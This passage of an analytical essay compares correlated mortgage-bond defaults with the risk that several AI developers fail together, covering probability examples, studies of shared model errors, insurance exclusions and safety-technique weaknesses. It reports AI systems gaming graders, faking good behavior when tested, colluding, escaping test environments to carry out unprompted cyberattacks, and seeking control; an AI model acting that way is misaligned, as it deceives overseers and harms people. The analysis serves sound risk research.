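The correlation and house-price explanations are compatible, and for mortgage CDOs they largely describe the same mistake. Bad incentives are compatible with both and help explain why banks exploited a lenient assumption and why so few people questioned it. The claim that the formula itself caused the failure is harder to reconcile with the others, because the same formula with a higher correlation would have ruled out the AAA ratings.

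They differ more in what they imply about the common charge that the agencies "assumed independence". If the formula was at fault, the charge is misleading, because a copula is meant to link defaults. If the correlations were too low, the charge is exaggerated, because an asset correlation of 0.3 is well above zero, though far below the roughly 0.8 that some specialists obtained by modeling the loans.

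The charge of assuming independence is closest to the truth if the error was in forecasting house prices, because anyone who ignored the possibility of a national fall was treating the bonds as nearly independent. But Lehman's analysts did consider a national fall and gave it a 5% chance. Where an agency gave more AAA ratings than its own model supported, the model's assumptions explain only part of the result. For mortgage CDOs, it is more accurate to say that the agencies assumed bonds from different mortgage pools had little risk in common.

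## The same argument applied to many AI developers

Several companies are developing advanced AI, and any of them might fail in a way that causes a catastrophe, for example by losing control of a powerful system. An analyst who wants to know the total risk could estimate each developer's chance of failure and combine the estimates as if the failures were independent. The collapse of mortgage CDOs suggests an argument against doing this, with four premises:

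1. Multiplying separate estimates for each developer assumes that developers fail independently.
2. Developers share hidden conditions, such as a flaw in a training method that they all use.
3. When such a condition holds, many developers fail at about the same time.
4. Harm grows faster than the number of failures, because several failures at once overwhelm the people who respond to them.

If all four are true, a very large catastrophe is more likely than the multiplied estimate implies.

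### Who makes the comparison

Few people seem to have made this argument in print. The essay *The Real AI Risk Isn’t Superintelligence. It’s Sameness* (Future Nexus, 2026) compares AI with the mortgage securities of 2008, whose models relied on data from an unusually calm period for house prices and defaults. But it warns that banks, hospitals and other institutions will make the same mistakes because they rely on the same few AI models. It doesn't discuss catastrophes caused by several AI developers.

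*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), by two Federal Reserve economists, comes closest to the mathematics. It applies Vasicek's one-factor model to AI agents, which are programs that take actions such as moving money or changing computer code. If many agents run on the same underlying model, a fault in that model affects all of them, and adding more agents doesn't reduce the danger. Rival developers train their own models, so this result applies to them only to the extent that those models share faults. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) argues similarly that when different models behave in correlated ways, adding more models can't reduce risk below a certain minimum.

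It is also hard to find anyone who estimates the risk of a catastrophe involving many developers by multiplying their failure probabilities. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, do this kind of multiplication to warn against it. They imagine ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time, with disaster only if all ten fail. The risk is one in ten billion if the techniques fail independently and 10% if they always fail together. However, separate developers may not back one another up as these techniques do.

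Some participants in informal online debates about whether to merge AI projects use something like multiplication across developers. They compare each project to drawing a ball from an urn of safe and dangerous AIs, so more projects mean more chances to draw a dangerous one. They want to know the chance of at least one failure, while the rating agencies needed the chance of many failures together. If each project's own risk stays the same, positive correlation between failures lowers the first probability and raises the second.

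### Ten developers with a 10% risk each

Suppose that ten developers each have a 10% chance of failure over some period. If they fail independently, the chance that none of them fails is 0.9^10, or 35%, so the chance of at least one failure is 65%. The chance that eight or more fail is

45 × 0.1^8 × 0.9² + 10 × 0.1^9 × 0.9 + 0.1^10

which is less than one in a million.

Now suppose that a bad condition, shared by all ten, holds 10% of the time. Each developer has an 82% chance of failure when it holds and a 2% chance when it doesn't, and within each case the developers fail independently. Each developer's overall risk is still 0.1 × 82% + 0.9 × 2%, or 10%. The chance of at least one failure is now

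0.1 × (1 − 0.18^10) + 0.9 × (1 − 0.98^10)

or about 26%. Eight or more failures happen almost only under the bad condition, where their probability is 74%, so their overall probability is about 7%. The shared condition has reduced the chance of at least one failure by more than half and made eight or more failures about 200,000 times as likely.

These figures assume a very strong link between developers' failures. The formula used earlier for a fall in house prices gives a correlation of 0.64 between any two developers' failures, while Moody's rarely assumed a default correlation above 0.15 for two investment-grade bonds. The table therefore adds a weaker condition. It also holds 10% of the time, but each developer's failure risk is 40% when it holds and 6.7% when it doesn't, which gives a correlation of 0.11.

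| Developers that fail | Independent | Weaker shared condition | Strong shared condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 65% | 55% | 26% |
| At least 2 | 26% | 22% | 11% |
| At least 3 | 7.0% | 10.6% | 10.1% |
| At least 5 | 0.16% | 3.7% | 10.0% |
| At least 8 | 0.00004% | 0.12% | 7.4% |
| All 10 | one in 10 billion | 0.001% | 1.4% |

The average number of developers that fail is one in every column. Even the weaker condition makes eight or more failures about 3,300 times as likely as under independence, although it hardly changes the chance of at least one. An analyst who assumed independence could therefore get the chance of at least one failure roughly right and still underestimate the chance of the worst outcomes by a factor of thousands.

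### When several failures do more harm than their sum

Correlation alone doesn't raise the expected harm. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that expected losses add up whether or not the losses are independent. If ten failures did ten times as much harm as one, the shared condition would concentrate the harm in fewer periods but leave the average unchanged, as with the expected loss on a whole pool of bonds. The conclusion that the average harm is also higher depends on the argument's fourth premise.

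Suppose governments and security teams can contain two failures at once, and every further failure does its full damage. The average number of uncontained failures is then 0.08 if developers fail independently, 0.23 under the weaker shared condition and 0.62 under the strong one. Expected damage is about seven times as high under the strong condition as under independence, even though the average total number of failures is the same.

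According to Sienicki and Sienicki, disruptions that a society could handle separately may do more damage when they coincide. Damage to infrastructure can disrupt communications, which makes it harder to coordinate a response, while economic losses leave less money for repairs. Sienicki and Sienicki do not claim that this is the most likely route to disaster, and they note that a single action could also cause enormous harm.

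The timing of a failure also matters. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a set of lecture slides on the financial system, Danielsson (2026) gives the example of a cyberattack on a financial firm, which would be an expensive incident on a calm day but would have made the crisis worse on October 1, 2008, shortly after Lehman Brothers collapsed. A shared condition can likewise cause one failure while society is already dealing with others.

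A single event can also make a failure both more likely and more severe. Nagaraj and Lee break the expected harm from an AI agent into three factors: the probability of a harmful action, its severity and how far its effects reach. An attacker who takes over an agent can increase all three at once. In their simulation, attacks occurred in 3% of the agent's sessions but accounted for 98% of the worst 1%. The average harm was 2.1 times the figure they got by estimating the three factors separately and multiplying them. They chose the inputs for illustration, so the 2.1 is not a measurement of real agents. But multiplying separate estimates understates the expected harm whenever the factors rise together. An analyst can still add the expected harm from each developer, but only if each figure already allows for the extra severity of a failure during a wider crisis.

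### Correlated automation failure

*What failure looks like* (2019), by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, describes one way many AI systems might fail together. Society comes to depend so heavily on automated systems that it could not recover from a "correlated automation failure", in which many of them stop working as intended at once. Some of these systems seek influence, and they behave well as long as that is the best way to keep it. Once society can't recover from such a failure, they may gain more by competing for control after one than by continuing to cooperate.

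In this scenario, a change in incentives affects all the systems at the same time and links their failures, even if they share no defect. Mortgage models contain nothing similar, because a homeowner does not usually gain from a national wave of defaults.

A commenter on Christiano's post objected that the systems with the most influence also have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they should try to prevent one. All the world's leaders could launch coups on the same day, but that is unlikely because they would need some way to coordinate. Another commenter replied that a group can fail together without much coordination, as when many Chinese military commanders became warlords in the same period. Each commander could respond separately to the same weak central government, so the third premise doesn't require a conspiracy. However, this example doesn't show that AI systems would have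 similar incentives.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) gives the fourth premise more support. It contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, in which a very powerful AI causes a sudden disaster, with an "accumulative" one, in which many smaller disruptions gradually weaken institutions, markets and public trust until a modest shock sets off a collapse. The early disruptions use up society's ability to absorb losses, much as early defaults use up the tranches that protect a senior investor.

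Uncorrelated failures could also cause this kind of collapse, even if they happen years apart, as long as society recovers from disruptions more slowly than new ones arrive. Suppose earlier disruptions have reduced the number of failures that responders can contain from two to none. In the ten-developer example, the chance of more failures than they can contain then rises from 7% to 65% if developers fail independently, but only from 10% to 26% under the strong shared condition, so independent failures become the greater danger.

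### Which tranche society holds

If one failure is enough to cause a catastrophe, correlation lowers the risk, and the multiplied estimate is too high. Society is then like a junior investor, who loses money as soon as one bond defaults. If a catastrophe requires most of the developers to fail, society is like a senior investor, and correlation raises the risk. In the ten-developer example, both shared conditions lower the risk if one or two failures are enough to cause a catastrophe and raise it if three or more are needed.

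The result for a single failure holds for any shared condition. Let *P* be each developer's risk under a given condition, with an average of 10% across conditions. The chance that nobody fails is the average of (1 − *P*)^10. This curve bends upward, so its average can't be lower than 0.9^10, its value when *P* is 10%. A shared condition therefore never raises the chance of at least one failure above 65% if each developer's overall risk stays at 10%. If all ten always fail together, that chance falls to 10%.

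Whether one failure is enough to cause a catastrophe depends on how easily the other developers and governments could limit the damage. People who think destruction is much easier than defense expect one uncontrolled AI to be enough, even if other developers have safe ones. On the opposite view, one successful developer could share its safety methods or use its AI to protect everyone else. At the extreme, a catastrophe then happens only if all ten developers fail. The probability of that is one in ten billion if failures are independent, the same as in Dung and Mai's example, and 1.4% under the strong shared condition.

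In a comment on Christiano's post, Carl Shulman imagined an intermediate case in which AI systems take over the United States and China while Japan keeps control of its own. In such a world, the harm grows with each failure, so society's position is more like owning the whole pool than owning one tranche. Shulman considered such a mixed outcome less likely than either near-total control or near-total loss of control.

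The junior-tranche objection is mathematically correct, but it applies only if the 10% estimate for each developer already includes the bad condition. An analyst who overlooks the condition would estimate each developer's risk at 2%. Multiplying gives an 18% chance of at least one failure and about a one in a trillion chance of eight or more, when the true figures are 26% and 7%. The analyst therefore underestimates the risk whichever tranche society holds. Anyone who dismissed the possibility of a national fall in house prices made the same mistake about mortgage bonds.

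Shared flaws may also raise each developer's own risk. A developer that relies on several safety techniques has a catastrophe only if all of them fail, which puts it in the position of a senior investor. If the techniques share a weakness, the developer is less safe than it appears. Correlation among one developer's safeguards is therefore harmful, even if correlation between developers would reduce the chance that at least one developer fails.

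The comparison with tranches has a limit. An investor can hold spare capital to cover a loss, but Nagaraj and Lee argue that no reserve can undo irreversible harm. They conclude that such harm can only be prevented, for example by making the most dangerous actions impossible for an AI agent to take.

### Whether the first failure would warn the others

When failures share a cause, one failure is also evidence about the risk of others. In the example with the strong condition, one developer's failure raises the probability that the condition holds from 10% to 82%. The risk for each of the others then rises from 10% to 0.82 × 82% + 0.18 × 2%, or about 68%. Correlation therefore makes an early failure a useful warning if the other developers have time to act on it.

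Suppose five developers release their systems first, and the other five wait and cancel their releases if any of the first five fails. No more than five can then fail, so the 7% chance of eight or more failures disappears. Developers can still change or cancel systems they haven't released, but a bond investor in 2007 had no comparable option because lenders had already made the loans.

For the warning to work, people must notice the failure, recognize that its cause may be shared, and stop before the others fail. Each step can go wrong. Banks, for example, kept using the Gaussian copula after the correlation crisis of May 2005. A developer might likewise blame a rival's failure on carelessness, especially if stopping would mean falling behind. In Christiano's scenario the systems fail at roughly the same time, so there may be no time to stop. The objection is strongest for failures that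 are visible, limited and spread over months or years, and weak if the first failure is already a catastrophe.

### Missing data and calm periods

Mortgage analysts had records of millions of loans, while nobody has a record of AI catastrophes. Those records gave the analysts a large advantage in estimating the risk of individual failures, but a smaller one in estimating correlation, because they covered hardly any independent episodes of national stress.

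With AI, both kinds of estimate are guesses. Nagaraj and Lee note that harmful actions by agents are rare and that attackers change their methods, so past frequencies are a poor guide to future ones. They call estimating such risks from real data the main unsolved problem. The 82% and 2% in the ten-developer example are also invented, so the example can't show how likely a catastrophe is.

Separate risk estimates for each developer don't determine how likely it is that at least one will fail, or that many will. If ten developers each have a 10% risk, the chance of at least one failure could be anywhere from 10%, if all ten always fail together, to 100%, if exactly one always fails. The second case could roughly occur if the first developer to build a dangerous system prevented its rivals from building theirs. The chance of eight or more failures could be anywhere from zero to 12.5%. If the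 failures were independent, the chance of at least one would be 65%, and the chance of eight or more would be less than one in a million. Both figures lie within these ranges, but the 10% estimate gives no reason to prefer them to the rest. Someone who uses them needs a separate argument that the developers have little risk in common.

A long period without disasters may not provide that argument. *The Flattening* (Hatmi, 2026) gives the example of an organization whose employees all rely on the same AI model. Their work becomes more accurate, so losses stay low in normal quarters, but the remaining errors are shared and happen together in a crisis. Similarly, in the example with the strong condition, an observer who saw only good periods would estimate each developer's risk at 2% and find no correlation. The 0.06 correlation measured between mortgage pools had the same problem.

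A calm period is evidence against a shared flaw if the flaw would already have caused failures. Under the strong condition, the chance that all ten developers avoid failure is 0.18^10, or about one in 28 million, so if a single period passes without failures, the condition almost certainly did not hold during it. But if the flaw causes failures only in systems more capable than today's, a calm period leaves the flaw's probability at 10%. The mortgage data from calm years fit the second case, because the loans had not yet gone through a national fall in house prices.

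## Evidence on whether AI developers' failures share causes

No AI developer has caused a catastrophe, so the evidence for the argument's second premise, that developers share hidden conditions, is indirect. Researchers have compared the everyday mistakes of different companies' models, studied the training methods the companies share, and asked whether the usual safety techniques fail under the same conditions. News reports and insurers' behavior provide some weaker evidence.

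### Measuring agreement beyond chance

Two accurate models agree most of the time because both are usually right. If each answers 90% of questions correctly and their errors are independent, both are right on 81% of the questions and both are wrong on 1%, so their results match 82% of the time. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from a measure called error consistency, which removes this chance agreement:

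error consistency = (observed match − expected match) / (1 − expected match)

If the two models' results match on 91% of the questions, their error consistency is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. For models with equal error rates, error consistency is the same quantity as the default correlation between two bonds. At 0.5, both models are wrong on the same 5.5% of the questions, which is also how often the senior tranche fails in the two-bond example.

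Goel and colleagues refined the measure. Their version, CAPA, counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for each model's confidence. A score of zero still means that two models agree as often as independent models of the same accuracy would.

These baselines treat all questions as equally hard. Suppose that two models each get 2% of the easy half of a test wrong and 18% of the hard half, with independent errors within each half. They are then both wrong on 1.64% of the questions, instead of the 1% expected if all questions were equally hard, and their error consistency is 0.07. Difficulty acts as a shared factor, much like house prices. This makes it harder to tell whether two models reason alike, but when adding up risks, difficulty counts as a real common cause as long as the developers' systems will face the same hard situations.

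### Shared wrong answers

In the largest comparison, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared over 350 language models, the type of AI behind chatbots. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two gave the same wrong answer to questions they both got wrong.

| Source of the answers | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random wrong answers |
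|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Sharing a developer made little difference on Helm. In Kim and colleagues' regression, two models of average accuracy from different companies give the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both err, and coming from the same company adds only two percentage points. For two models from different companies that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average, the figure rises to about 74%.

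Some of this agreement probably comes from the questions, because exam writers include wrong answers that look right. If 70% of mistaken models choose the most tempting of three wrong options and the rest split evenly, two independent models that are both wrong will give the same answer 54% of the time. Accurate models may agree more because they miss only the questions with a very tempting wrong answer. The measure also leaves out how often both models are wrong, which is what matters for joint failures.

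Kim and colleagues simulated hiring by 20 firms, each interviewing the top quarter of applicants for similar jobs. If the firms ranked applicants at random, 0.75^20, or 0.3%, would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model to rank them, about 20% got none. The gap overstates how much different models share errors, because any sensible method would reject some weak applicants everywhere and two firms sometimes drew the same model. Still, multiplying the firms' rejection rates would have underestimated the share of applicants with no interviews by a factor of about 60.

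Goel and colleagues used CAPA, a measure of how much models' mistakes overlap, and found that leading models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. They also had nine models grade other models' answers. The graders gave higher marks to models that resembled themselves, even after the researchers adjusted for those models' actual accuracy. This matters for safety because developers increasingly use AI to check AI, and a checker from a rival company may miss the same errors as the model it checks.

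Newer studies point the same way, with smaller samples and some problems of their own:

- *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research.
- *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested rough numerical estimates. Errors by different models had a correlation of 0.59, and models from the same family were not measurably more alike than others.
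- *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) asked four models about the features of 300 writing systems. The models wrongly attributed the same features, with an average correlation of 0.91 after an adjustment for how common each feature is.

The forecasting result is less dramatic than it looks, because chance in how an event turns out affects the errors of everyone who forecasts it. For example, two people who both correctly put an event at 50% will miss by the same amount whether or not it happens. The human figures include this effect too, but they come from different questions, so the comparison is rough.

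The study of numerical estimates converts the correlation of 0.59 into an "effective number" of models with the formula Moody's used for its diversity score. Thirty models count as 30 / (1 + 29 × 0.59), or about 1.65 independent ones, and adding more models could never raise that above 1.7. Moody's counted 100 similar bonds as about seven. Mistakes in the answer key could also make the models' errors look correlated, since every model that gave the right answer would appear to be wrong. But when the researchers removed the 5.5% of questions with suspect answers, the average error that the models shared changed by only about 5%.

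Some leading models avoid weaknesses that others share. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) scored how far models deviated on 62 tasks. One group of models had nearly the same pattern of scores, with an average correlation of 0.90. Another group deviated much less on some tasks. On the five tasks that separated the models most, its scores were below 30%, while the first group's were above 80%. A pool that includes both groups is therefore more diverse than one drawn only from the first.

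### Training methods that favor the same trait

Wrong answers to exam questions are very different from a loss of control. The way developers train their models may be a more worrying shared cause of failure.

Leading developers use reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behavior more common. This can produce a reward seeker, a model that works out what will earn a high score and acts on it. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward seeking from reward hacking, which is earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend. A reward seeker might see a way to cheat on a programming task but do the task properly because it concludes that the grader would probably catch the cheating. It then behaves as the developer wanted, but its reason for doing so disappears once the checks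 stop. If several companies' models had this trait, it would be a case of frailty, a shared risk factor that nobody observes.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, sets out a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

An earlier forum post, *Physics of RL*, proposes that more varied training makes reward seeking more likely, and uses a toy model to explain why. On each task, the AI can either think about what the grader will reward or rely on a skill specific to that task. Training strengthens whichever approach earns more reward, and the AI gets better at each approach with use. Thinking about the grader carries over to other tasks more than a specific skill does.

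Suppose a model can approach each task either with a skill specific to that task or by thinking about the grader. Practicing either approach on a task improves it there by one unit, but practice at thinking about the grader also improves that approach by a tenth of a unit on every other task. With a single task, neither approach has an advantage. With 100 tasks, practicing both approaches once on each task improves thinking about the grader by 1 + 99 × 0.1, or 10.9 units per task, while each specific skill improves by one. In the post's simulations, reward seeking could start out very rare and still take over if the training tasks were varied enough.

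The result depends on reward seeking having some advantage on average and carrying over at least as well as specific skills do. One commenter objected that thinking about the grader may not be worth learning if it only helps an AI that already has the specific skill. The post warns against taking its details too seriously.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) provides some evidence from a real training run. Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI took four versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one RL run without safety training. They trained each version on invented documents stating that its grader wanted one thing and that another authority, such as its users, wanted something else. Later versions sided more often with the grader.

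The finding may not hold for every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3, whose developers have published versions from before and after RL, and found no such effect. This was a student project on a different model, and the toy model allows for training runs that are not varied enough to produce reward seeking. But unless researchers can say in advance how much variety is enough, no negative result could count against the theory.

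Each test used one developer's model, so neither shows that the trait appears across companies. The closest thing to a comparison is a forum comment by the researcher Schoen, who cites work by Anthropic and says that early versions of Claude without additional safety training behave much like OpenAI's. If that is right, safety training accounts for much of the difference between the companies' finished models, so it matters whether their safety training has the same weaknesses.

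### Safety techniques that fail under the same conditions

Dung and Mai, who gave the earlier example of ten safeguards, also examined seven existing or proposed alignment techniques, which aim to keep AI systems from doing harm. They judged whether each of seven conditions could make each technique fail. The table shows their judgments for five of the techniques, where "Yes" means that the condition could defeat the technique.

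| Condition | Human feedback | AI feedback | Weak-to-strong | Debate | Representation engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers won't accept the cost of safety | no | no | no | unclear | no |
| AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| The model learns early to fake good behavior | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| AI systems collude | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
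| Narrow training causes broad misbehavior | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Checking work is no easier than doing it | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Good behavior in training does not carry over | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

With human or AI feedback, a person or another model rates the system's answers, and training favors highly rated answers. Weak-to-strong training uses a less capable supervisor to teach a more capable model. In debate, two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge. Representation engineering finds the internal patterns that correspond to concepts such as honesty and changes them directly.

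The first three techniques share five of the seven conditions. They are also cheap and easy to add to existing training, and human feedback is standard across the industry. The techniques that fail for different reasons tend to cost more or need more research. Scientist AI, one of the two missing from the table, would give up goal-directed behavior and would probably be less capable. Competition therefore pushes developers toward the same safeguards, much as competition between banks spread the same way of building CDOs.

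Dung and Mai compared techniques rather than companies, and they call their analysis exploratory. A "yes" in their table means only that a technique could fail, and the table gives no probabilities. It also doesn't show whether a condition would arise at several developers at once. A sudden jump in ability might happen at one company first, while a general tendency for good behavior not to carry over would probably affect all of them.

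Different companies' tests of finished models may also share a weakness. OpenAI reports that models' awareness of being tested has already affected alignment test results, with examples from its own models and Anthropic's. If models behave better when they detect a test, several companies could overestimate their models' safety for the same reason.

### Few models, similar timing

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) argues that training advanced models costs so much that there will be few of them, so many AI agents will run on a few similar models and share their failure modes, security holes and biases. This is a strong reason to expect one developer's customers to fail together. But like Nagaraj and Lee's result, it applies to rival developers only if their models share flaws.

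Rival developers' failures could also happen close together in time. By the end of 2025, the models of OpenAI and some of its rivals were about equally capable. If a flaw becomes dangerous only above some higher level of capability, developers who stay this close could reach that level at nearly the same time, with little chance to learn from one another's failures.

OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading developers, have each disclosed that their AI agents escaped test environments and carried out cyberattacks on companies without being instructed to, Reuters reported in October (Saini 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

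These are actual failures of the same kind at separate developers, so they are more relevant than wrong answers on a test. But two cases can't establish a correlation, and similar failures may have different causes.

### Why insurers want to exclude AI

Insurers have more reason than most to care about simultaneous failures. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 companies, each with a 1% chance a year of a $1 million loss. If the losses are independent, the insurer pays close to 100 claims, or about $100 million, every year. If all the losses come from a fault in one AI model that occurs once a century, the average cost is the same, but the insurer pays nothing for decades and then owes $10 billion.

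From late 2025, several insurers sought to exclude AI losses from their policies. Until then, ordinary business policies often covered such losses by default because they didn't mention AI. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, illustrates the worry with a faulty AI inspection system on a production line, which could approve an entire defective batch before anyone noticed and turn one bad product into thousands of identical claims at once. Insurers also have few past losses on which to base their prices.

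In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, released optional clauses excluding damage that arises from generative AI. One excludes bodily injury, property damage and harms such as defamation. By July more insurers were filing with state regulators to use the clauses, but nobody knew how many would adopt them (Jergler, 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*). A lawyer who handles insurance disputes expected rapid adoption, though she thought some insurers might charge extra for AI risks rather than exclude them.

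The market has not settled since. In September most insurers' policies still didn't mention AI, according to *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026). *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that by November AI exclusions were spreading through general liability policies and policies for professional mistakes. That month the insurance specialist Erin Kenneally said insurers were excluding AI from policies faster than they were adding cover for it (Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*).

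John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, opposes broad AI exclusions. He told investors in October that there had been very few AI claims so far and that the industry still needed to understand how the risks add up. Marsh has an interest in keeping AI insurable because brokers earn money by arranging cover, but his point about claims is fair. Insurers are excluding AI because they fear a correlated loss, though they have not yet had one.

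The insurers also mostly fear losses among many customers of one AI system, not across several developers. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned in its October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public that a catastrophic AI incident could cost more than insurers can cover. A single failure could be that large without any correlation between companies. Still, the insurers' behavior shows that firms with money at stake are unwilling to assume that AI losses will be independent.

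### Unequal failure rates are not independent failures

Leading models differ greatly in their rates of some failures, as the two groups in *Response drift across frontier large language models* did. This does not rule out shared causes, because models with different failure rates may still fail on the same questions.

Suppose that two models are asked 100 questions that neither can answer, and each either guesses or admits that it doesn't know. The first guesses on 60 questions and the second on five. If the guesses are independent, both models guess on about three of the same questions. But with the same rates of guessing, all five of the second model's guesses could fall among the first model's 60, or none of them could.

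Mortgage bonds also failed at different rates from a shared cause. A-rated subprime bonds defaulted about half as often as BBB ones, but the same fall in house prices hurt both.

A careful developer and a careless one can be exposed to the same hidden condition. Suppose a bad condition holds 10% of the time. The careless developer has a 90% chance of failure when it holds and a 10% chance otherwise, while the careful one has a 20% chance when it holds and a 0.2% chance otherwise. Their overall risks are 18% and 2.2%, so the careless developer is about eight times as likely to fail. If their failures are otherwise independent, the chance that both fail is 1.8%, more than four times the 0.4% found by multiplying their overall risks.

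Large differences in failure rates are evidence against the stronger claim that common training methods determine how often all models fail. If dangerous failures vary as much between developers, some developers might be barely exposed to a shared flaw. To find out whether failures are independent, researchers have to compare the models question by question, as Kim and colleagues did.

### From everyday errors to catastrophes

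The correlations measured in these studies may not hold for catastrophic failures. If we treat the 0.59 from the study of numerical estimates as an asset correlation, the Gaussian copula gives two developers with a 10% risk each a failure correlation of about 0.32, which lies between the weaker and the strong shared conditions in the ten-developer example. Using that figure to estimate catastrophe risk would repeat what S&P seems to have done when it took a correlation of 0.3 from company debt and applied it to mortgage bonds.

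Everyday errors may overstate the link between developers' risks of catastrophe, because the causes differ. Models trained on similar text tend to have the same gaps in their knowledge, which can explain shared wrong answers. A catastrophe would probably also require failures in security, containment or management, and a company's staff can avoid these even if its model has the same flaws as everyone else's.

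They could also understate it, because ordinary tests don't put models under the conditions in which a catastrophe would happen. Similarly, correlations between house prices in different regions were low until the national slump. Finance offers a little evidence on whether AI systems stay linked under stress. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, studied the holdings of 10,957 American investment managers from 2013 to 2024. In periods of market stress, the spread of returns widened by 41% among managers who did not rely on AI but by only 8% among those who did, a change too small to distinguish from chance. The AI users' returns therefore stayed about as close together as before. Meng and Chen caution that their data are quarterly and include few crises.

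The strongest evidence of shared failures concerns mistakes on exam questions, which matter least for estimating the risk of catastrophe. Hundreds of models from many companies make similar mistakes on these questions, which is a good reason not to assume by default that AI systems fail independently. Reward seeking is much closer to the kind of flaw that could cause a catastrophe, but the evidence on it comes from one OpenAI training run, one failed replication and a brief comment about Claude. A more direct test would put several companies' unreleased models through the same containment and deception scenarios and record which ones fail together. This test could still miss a shared flaw if the models recognized it as a test.
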